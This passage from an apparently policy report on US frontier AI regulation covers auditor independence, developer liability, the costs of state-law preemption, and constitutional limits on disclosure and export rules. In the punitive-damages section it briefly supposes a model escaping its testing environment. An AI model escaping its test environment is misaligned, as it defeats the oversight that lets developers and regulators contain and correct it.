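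The best test of how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system reported far more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks.

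Copying this in AI would be fairly simple. The under secretary could collect a fee from each very large developer and assign it an IVO for a fixed term. But few organizations can assess a frontier model, so for some years the under secretary might have only two or three to choose from. Congress has also rejected the idea once. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit raters to some bonds, but the final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never set up the system.

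The July bill relies on weaker remedies. It would require IVOs to disclose their funding, and Lori Trahan's office says the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on their independence.

An auditor that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access, which the company can refuse if it disliked the last report. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and in a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report would not by itself have supported the company's conclusion about the dangers of automated research. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered models at four developers, METR acknowledged that the need for good relations with the companies had shaped how it worked.

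Personal ties are another concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges may be right about the rules, but applying them strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to audit AI companies.

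Large consulting firms can supply evaluators who have fewer friends at the laboratories, but the firms have their own business interests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it would not depend on Anthropic. But it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it might hesitate to publish findings that would frighten them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them.

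### Suing developers

Lawsuits require no inspectors. A person whom an AI system injures can already sue in state court, usually for negligence. The injured person has to prove that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused the injury. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost is less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent:

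cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of harm.

If a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, the expected saving is $5 million and the developer should run the test. This calculation is harder when neither side can estimate the probabilities, as is usually the case with frontier models.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Advocates of applying it to AI like it because the developer, which knows most about its models, would have to decide which safety research to do and pay if it was wrong, and a jury would not have to decide what research it should have done. Opponents say strict liability would make a developer pay for misuse that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and might keep useful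 models off the market.

Product liability combines elements of both. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design, a missing warning or a flaw in a particular item. Courts have often treated software as a service, to which these rules may not apply. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed in a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Later that year the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits may be only part of the reason, since lawmakers were also pressuring the company.

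In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the question by defining AI systems as products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the Justice Department could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would give courts more familiar law to apply than the duty of care that Senate negotiators have discussed.

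On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft proposal meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Should compliance protect a company in court?

Other proposals, like California's SB 813, would make such suits harder to win. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025 to protect developers when professionals such as doctors make mistakes using their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model.

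Supporters of such shields argue that a voluntary system needs to reward developers for taking part, since a developer has little reason to let an IVO search its files if the results will only help someone sue. A shield also gives a careful company some certainty, since a jury that has just heard about a disaster may think any precaution was inadequate.

If a developer has a complete shield, victims cannot sue it when an IVO wrongly certifies a dangerous model, so liability no longer provides a second check when the IVO's review fails. If the IVO has immunity like that in the FRONTIER Act, most victims cannot sue the IVO either. Connecticut's approach avoids this by treating a certificate as evidence in the developer's favor, which a victim can try to rebut. The FRONTIER Act does not shield developers, so a victim could still sue the developer of a model that an IVO had approved.

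### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can spend $2 billion to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion in expected damages, and a developer that cares only about money will not take it. Economists call a company that cannot pay the full damages it owes "judgment-proof." For a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed most people, expected damages would be close to zero.

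Victims would also struggle to prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded with textbooks or a rival's model, or that the terrorist's crime relieved the developer of responsibility. If the terrorist had downloaded the model and run it privately, there might be no record of the conversation. Incident reports and outside assessments could preserve evidence of what the developer knew, so lawsuits would work better alongside audits than in place of them.

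The usual answer to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance. AI Frontiers prefers it to developer-paid IVOs because an insurer that approves a reckless developer loses its own money. An insurer could demand inspections and charge developers less if they take better precautions. Owners of American nuclear power plants already have to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion.

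Insurance raises the limit on liability but doesn't remove it. An insurer that covers the first $20 billion of damage loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It would also have to set prices without any record of past AI catastrophes. Mandatory insurance would probably help a lot in preventing large accidents, but much less in preventing the largest ones.

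Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts instead impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose one in 1,000 incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would become a disaster that caused $1 trillion more damage than anyone could pay for. Each incident would then carry an extra $1 billion of expected harm, which a court could add to the damages. The developer would pay for the risk before a disaster could bankrupt it or shut down the courts.

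The proposal would make developers pay for dangers that ordinary lawsuits miss, but American law would have to change substantially to allow it. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, a $1 billion award would be 200 times its loss. Expert witnesses would also have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure, and they would disagree enormously. A model's escape from its testing environment might be the clearest warning of all, but if it damaged nothing, nobody would have a loss to sue over.

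## Whether differing state laws cost enough to justify replacing them

Supporters of preemption argue that the differences between state AI laws cost companies a lot. Their figures cover every state law on AI, including rules for employers and hospitals. Opponents answer that the three laws on frontier models (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) are nearly the same and cover very few companies. Both could be right, because they are usually talking about different laws.

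The two sides also mean different things by cost. A developer that obeys a state law pays for the duty itself, such as writing a safety framework, and then pays a bit more to satisfy other states' versions of that duty. What Congress could save the developer by passing a national law is

saving = cost of obeying all the state laws − cost of obeying the federal law.

If a federal law replaces state laws but keeps the same duty, developers save only the extra cost of complying with different versions of it. If Congress removes the state laws without replacing them, developers save the full cost of compliance, but the public loses whatever protection the laws gave. An estimate of the total cost of state regulation can therefore be far larger than the cost of the differences between states.

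### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). According to CFO Dive, the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. It published the estimate while House leaders were considering putting a moratorium in the defense bill. S&P Global (2025) described it as the amount the federal government would save from a ten-year pause on state AI laws.

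Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, got $39 billion of the total from cheaper government contracts:

1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on consultants, accountants and similar contractors, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade.
2. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive.
3. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would increase AI use at these contractors by 20 percent, and multiplied the two percentages to get a 3 percent gain in productivity.
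4. Competition would make the contractors pass the gain on in lower prices, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The third step works only if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. If 40 in a hundred already use it, a 20 percent increase adds eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. In another version, CCIA used a productivity gain of 25 percent and arrived at $65 billion. CCIA assumed the 20 percent figure in both versions.

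The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. That is about $660 billion that year, of which the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent, or $114 billion. Smaller amounts for the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

This calculation attributes the entire gain from AI to preemption. Wagener compared an economy with preemption and all of Penn Wharton's projected growth to one with neither, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress overrode the states. But Penn Wharton published its forecast of AI's effect two months after the Senate had voted to let states keep regulating, so the 1.5 percent is more naturally read as growth it expected under the laws of the time.

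Wagener's own assumption about contractors gives a much smaller number. If preemption raises AI use by 20 percent, and growth rises in proportion, preemption accounts for one sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion. If state laws reduce the gain by only 1 percent, the figure is under $6 billion. CCIA's estimate contains no evidence of how much state rules discourage businesses from using AI, though some may well do so. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the state laws, such as preventing fraud or injuries.

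Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's AI discrimination law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to estimate the effect of applying such a law nationwide. But if every state had Colorado's law, state laws would not differ, so the Chamber was estimating the cost of a strict rule, which would be just as high if Congress wrote it. Nobody can check the Colorado projection against actual results, because the state replaced the law before it took effect.

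### A rough check on the frontier laws

No independent economist seems to have estimated what differing AI laws cost. The nearest official figure is from 2019, when consultants working for California's attorney general estimated that businesses would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply with the state's 2018 privacy law. They assumed initial costs of about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. The total was large mainly because the law might cover hundreds of thousands of businesses.

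The heavier duties in the frontier laws probably apply to about a dozen developers. If each spent $2 million on each of the three state laws, the total would be $72 million. Assessing catastrophic risk is harder than writing a privacy notice, so suppose that each developer spends ten times as much every year. Over a decade that comes to $7.2 billion, and most of it would pay for duties that a federal law would probably impose too.

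This is only a rough guess, and it leaves out the cost of products that companies delay or never launch, which CCIA was trying to capture. But the frontier laws could cost close to $600 billion only if they held back the use of AI across the whole economy, which a duty to publish a safety framework is unlikely to do. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

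### Bills, laws and the companies they cover

Counts of state AI bills overstate the patchwork because most bills fail. A company may pay lawyers to follow a failed bill, but it never has to comply with it. Using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) up to July 2025, CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. New York enacted five of its 131 bills, and Massachusetts enacted none of its 54. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber nonetheless argued that the thousand bills introduced by June had "created a fragmented regulatory landscape."

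The count of 131 enacted laws is also a poor measure of burden, since most state AI laws place no duties on companies that build or use AI. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* found that state legislation mostly concerns funding and economic development, product safety, and institutions for governing AI. CCIA warned that states could pass two or three AI laws each year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws," but it did not name two existing laws that conflict. NCSL, whose data CCIA used, disagrees with CCIA and "strongly opposes" overriding state laws, S&P Global reported.

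The patchwork argument is strongest for laws that impose duties on businesses that use AI. A small company that hires in both Colorado and Texas may need a lawyer to work out which discrimination rules apply.

This weakens the case for the FRONTIER Act as relief for small businesses, because the July bill leaves such laws in place. It would simplify the law for a few very rich companies but do almost nothing for an employer with offices in Denver and Dallas.

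Lawyers disagree about how different the three frontier AI laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine found "the same core regulatory template" in all of them. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, called New York's law "another unique state standard," citing its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) similarly pointed to Illinois's yearly audit requirement.

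Despite these differences, a developer can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each subject. For example, a report that reaches California after three days would be ahead of the state's deadline. Congress would have a much stronger reason to step in if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

The states have also removed some differences themselves. New York's original bill defined large developers by computing power, and Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments also cut the top fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the bill with California's law or veto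 it.

However, New York gave up a reporting requirement when it narrowed its definition of a reportable incident to match California's. The original bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

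### A theft in March 2027

Suppose a developer has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over three years. It offers a frontier model in all three states, and its revenue in 2026 was well over $500 million, so each state treats it as a large developer. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 15 March 2027, it discovers that someone has stolen the model's weights.

If nobody has been hurt, the developer does not have to file an incident report with any of the three states. But if it ignored the security practices in its published framework, it could be fined up to $1 million in California and up to another $1 million in New York for a first violation. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

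If the developer learns at the same moment that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in all three states. The table shows the deadlines and the largest fines for failing to report. It includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act for comparison, assuming that its reporting system is running.

| | Nobody hurt | A patient has died | Largest fine for not reporting |
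| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services, by 30 March | $1 million |
| New York | No report | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on 18 March | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Illinois | No report | Emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on 18 March | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
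| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, by 9 a.m. on 18 March | Same | $1 million for each day |

If the attack is still under way and more patients could die, each of these laws requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

A developer that reported to none of the states could owe a total of $3 million if these were its first violations, or $7 million if it had broken the New York and Illinois laws before. The smaller sum is about 0.15 percent of its average yearly revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws do not clearly limit fines for a continuing violation to one a day.

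Most of the reporting work would be the same in each state. New York State Senate (2026) and the California text provide for the same four pieces of information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Illinois General Assembly requires the first three in a developer's report and includes the fourth in the state's reporting system. A developer could use one page of text for all of them but would have to send it to four offices.

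The developer's lawyers would also have to check when each reporting deadline began. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, while the New York and Illinois deadlines can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Registration is more repetitive. The developer gives New York and Illinois nearly identical details about its owners, renews them every two years in one state and every year in the other, and pays both states. A single safety framework can satisfy all three laws if it is detailed enough for New York.

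The Illinois audit is extra work, but the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit too. Replacing the state laws with that bill would save this developer some filings and legal checks. However, because the developer is in the "very large" tier, it would also face continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, so its total costs would probably go up.

However, the government would learn more under the federal bill, which is a better argument for it than the savings are. If the developer hid a harmless theft for 100 days after the federal deadline, it could owe $100 million, compared with nothing under the states' reporting rules.

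But the bill could not help by March 2027. Even if the new Congress enacted it unchanged on 1 February, the Commerce Department would have until 31 July to set up the reporting system.

Congress could also reduce duplication without preempting state laws, because all three states can accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own. New York would still want a copy of each report.

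### Cars, credit reports and privacy

Congress faced a similar argument over car exhaust in the 1960s. California was the first state to regulate it, and carmakers feared a different standard in every state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for an exemption. Ten years later it allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. Carmakers had to meet two standards at most, and more than a dozen states eventually chose California's.

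New cars emit about 98 to 99 percent less of most tailpipe pollutants than those of the 1960s, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Federal rules contributed too, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of letting California set its own standards, but it does show that carmakers could comply with two standards while both became much stricter. A similar AI law would let each state choose between the federal rules and an exact copy of California's. New York would then have to give up its 72-hour deadline unless California or Congress adopted it.

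The arrangement has proved less secure than it looked. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission to phase out sales of new gasoline cars, and California sued.

Congress set a ceiling for credit reporting in 1996, when it barred states from adding rules on several subjects, such as how credit bureaus share information, until 2004. Shortly before the bar expired, Congress made it permanent and gave everyone a right to free yearly credit reports, which several states had already introduced. Supporters of preemption can fairly say that Congress extended a good state idea to the whole country. Opponents can say that a temporary ceiling became permanent, which they feared would happen with the three-year limit in the June 2026 draft.

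Federal medical privacy law sets a minimum that states can exceed. Since 2003, hospitals and insurers have followed the federal rule along with stricter state rules on subjects such as mental-health records. Tracking the differences costs them money, but Congress has kept this arrangement.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and about twenty states have passed their own. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The true cost is probably much lower, because fewer than half the states have passed such laws and most of those copied Virginia's text more closely than California's. Nobody seems to have measured it, even though the first of these laws took effect in 2020.

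### Measuring the cost

Policymakers could avoid repeating that mistake with AI. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that register and charge those developers for running the system, so the number of companies and the size of the fees should become clear in 2027. The last major duties, Illinois's frameworks and audits, begin in January 2028. After those have been in force for a year, Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to collect three figures from each developer: what it would have spent on safety assessments and reports without any law, what its first state law added, and what each further state added, which is the only one of the three that is a cost of differing state laws.

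Developers that want preemption have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs, so investigators should look at staff hours and legal bills instead of relying on a survey. They should also check companies' internal records for delayed releases. A few cases where a company held back a finished model in New York for a month because of a rule that other states lacked could matter more than all the filing costs.

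The laws on businesses that use AI need a different test. The Census Bureau asks companies whether they use AI, so researchers could compare AI use at similar companies on either side of Colorado's border before and after the state's rewritten law takes effect. A sharp drop on the Colorado side would support CCIA's claim that state rules slow adoption, but it would not by itself show that a federal rule with the same duties would slow adoption less.

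If a dozen developers were each spending a few million dollars a year to handle the differences between three state laws, saving that money would be a weak reason to void those laws. The case for replacing them would then depend on whether the federal law protected people better, for instance by requiring developers to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt.

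## What the Constitution and existing statutes allow

Courts can void state AI laws, and may do so before Congress does. On 18 November 2026, a federal appeals court heard a challenge to a disclosure law, and its ruling could weaken disclosure laws well beyond that one. Courts can also limit the federal government by deciding whether a president may withhold money that Congress granted or use an export law to take a chatbot off the market. Few of these questions have reached a court in a case about AI, so lawyers argue mostly from cases on other subjects, including pigs, highways and greenhouse gases.

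### Can a state regulate a developer based elsewhere?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there had to pay for most of the changes. They argued that a state may not pass a law whose main practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

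The farmers also argued that the ban failed a test from a 1970 case because its burden on interstate trade was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost that argument by five votes to four, but six justices would still use the test in other cases.

*Ross* helps the states with frontier laws, because those laws treat out-of-state developers the same as in-state ones. The cost of publishing a safety framework is also small compared with the harm the laws are meant to prevent. Lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, have argued that courts should take the burden on out-of-state developers more seriously. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that courts have used the doctrine to strike down strict state health and safety laws, but thought it uncertain how many AI laws would be struck down.

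A California law that requires changes to an AI model itself imposes a heavier burden than the state's pork ban did, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for California, whereas a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. The shutdown power that Governor Newsom wants would be the hardest to defend, because an order could cut off a user in Nevada from a company in Washington State. A developer would surely cite the 1982 case in which four justices condemned an Illinois law that let the state block share sales between people who lived elsewhere.

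No court appears to have applied *Ross* to a law on frontier models. Congress could settle the matter by statute, since it can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid.

### Can a law make a company publish its risk assessments?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. It also protects companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply to a disclosure law:

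- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone has to say. The law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law has to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. The law has to be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most laws pass.

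Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices in anti-abortion pregnancy centers, partly because abortion was a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has since blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and another that required online services to assess risks to children.

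In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI relied on this trend when it sued over AB 2013, California's law on training data. The law requires developers to publish a summary covering twelve topics, including where their data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California answers that the summaries are facts about a product and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal.

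Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 in March 2026. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, because the law was not aimed at misleading advertising. He also said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed. At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

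Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting transparency laws on the ground that they help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

Nine days before the argument, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws, and its reasoning bears directly on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel applied intermediate scrutiny to reports on large companies' emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and let the state require them. The panel applied strict scrutiny to reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions and on the financial risks of climate change, and blocked both requirements. It reasoned that the risk reports would force companies to predict uncertain future conditions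 and make value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The ruling was preliminary, and the case now returns to the trial court. But the judges hearing xAI's appeal must follow it unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. The ruling probably helps California defend AB 2013, because a summary of past data collection looks more like an emissions figure than a forecast. xAI could reply that many of its datasets came from other people, just as suppliers' emissions come from other companies, though xAI at least knows what it collected.

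California's frontier law, SB 53, is more exposed in some places than in others.

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest precedent | Risk in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Reports of a company's own emissions, upheld | Low, since the report is mostly factual and stays confidential |
| Publish the safety framework | The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make social media companies disclose existing policies | Moderate, since the state chooses the subjects |
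| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Reports on climate-related financial risk, blocked | High, since an assessment is partly a prediction |

California would have good answers even on the last of these. A developer's assessment concerns a product it is about to release, while the climate reports concerned how weather and politics might affect a whole business. SB 53 also lets the developer choose its own method and thresholds. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state could more easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors.

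The climate panel also reasoned that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, without compelling anyone to speak. By the same logic, a state would take less legal risk by requiring developers to secure their model weights than by requiring them to describe their security measures to the public. Legislators chose disclosure because it was the mildest form of regulation, but the First Amendment may make it one of the harder forms to defend in court.

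Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could also affect the New York and Illinois laws. That is possible, but Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in either state, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied *Zauderer* generously. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

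### Can the government stop a release?

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts more readily accept licensing systems with strict safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the government has to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and bring the dispute before a judge promptly.

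Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply both lines of cases to AI. They think classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint of the first kind, so the government would have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think a system for approving models before release could survive if it had the procedural safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has some of these safeguards, but a developer would have reason to complain about waiting up to 45 days for ordinary court review.

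The First Amendment protects a model only if the model counts as speech. Mark and Scher believe that it likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government license to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A Ninth Circuit panel treated his source code as speech because he had written it for other people to read, but did not decide whether code that only machines read was also speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and never issued a new one after the government loosened its rules. Weights look more like machine code, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument.

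xAI takes the opposite view. In a suit against Colorado it argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). A court could accept that and still allow restrictions. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. That seems the best guide to a rule that restricts a model for its skill at hacking. A rule that restricted a model for its political opinions would be far harder to justify.

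Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models write. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it largely does, mainly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech. Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech because no person chooses what the model communicates. In 2025, the Florida judge in the Character Technologies case declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of the lawsuit. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

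### Can a president override state law?

A president has no general power to cancel state laws. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain foreign prisoners, in line with an international ruling. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that he could not displace state law by memorandum without authority from Congress. Federal agencies, too, can preempt state law only where Congress has given them the power.

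The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has suggested using a statute that bars states from prohibiting telecommunications services to preempt state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster. But a state can require a developer to publish a safety framework without prohibiting any telecommunications service. In a similar case in 2019, a court held that the commission could not broadly preempt state rules on internet service after disclaiming its own authority to regulate that service.

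Congress can preempt state law by regulating private companies or by giving them a right to be free of certain state rules. It cannot simply order states not to pass laws, as the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting. Some lawyers think a bare moratorium on state AI laws would violate that principle. Supporters could answer that a moratorium gives developers a right to be free of those laws, and careful drafting would probably make it constitutional. A bill like the FRONTIER Act is legally safer because it creates federal duties of its own.

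### Can an agency add conditions to federal money?

Congress can offer states money in return for policies it could not impose on them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold five percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition related to safe travel. The Court set a limit in 2012, when it ruled that Congress could not hold a "gun to the head" of states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid money unless they expanded the program.

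The broadband money that Trump's December 2025 order threatens is well under one percent of what all the states spend in a year, so most states could afford to refuse it, which weakens any argument that the threat coerces them. They would have a better argument that a law on chatbots or frontier models has little to do with laying cable. The administration could reply that people use AI over the internet.

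The states' best argument is that Congress never set this condition. Morrison Foerster suggested that the administration might rely on a phrase in the broadband statute about complying with federal, state and local law. But the phrase concerns whether local grant recipients obey the law, not whether states pass new laws. In Trump's first term, three federal appeals courts rejected similar conditions on police grants for cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, and one accepted them. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked a new set of immigration conditions on transportation money for twenty states.

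Courts have not tested the AI condition. Until the Commerce Department names the states with "onerous" AI laws and denies one of them money, a state would struggle to show a judge that it had lost anything.

### Can export controls take a model off the market?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

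It is doubtful that the act reaches that far. Users of Fable typed requests and got answers, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. In older guidance, Commerce treated access to software on a provider's computers as a service, not an export of the software. The House voted in 2024 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. The government could respond that a model releases controlled technology whenever it explains to a foreign user how to break into a computer. Judges often defer to such claims when officials cite national security.

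Even as the government reads it, the act gives no power to stop Americans from using an American model. A company that verified citizenship could keep serving citizens, so the power would shrink as identity checks improved. The power would also be of little use against a model whose weights anyone can already download, because the rules generally exempt published technology.

A developer would find it hard to sue, because the act exempts Commerce from the statute companies usually use to challenge agency decisions. That leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. One constitutional claim might be retaliation, since Anthropic had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon and the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials cannot use their regulatory power to punish speech they dislike. No court ruled on the directive before the company's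 models became available again.

### Can an agency license models without a new law?

Federal agencies probably cannot require licenses for AI models under existing statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic and political importance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court found that an old clause on pollution did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies away from coal. No statute clearly authorizes an agency to license AI models, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass one.

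The administration could argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply to AI because AI is a matter of national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to national security. Yet in February 2026 the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the tariffs concerned foreign affairs. The ruling makes it risky to base a licensing system on old emergency or export laws.

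A new statute would solve most of this problem, but only for the powers it spells out. For example, the office would face the same objection if the under secretary used the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks to make every developer wait for approval before a release.

### The other suits

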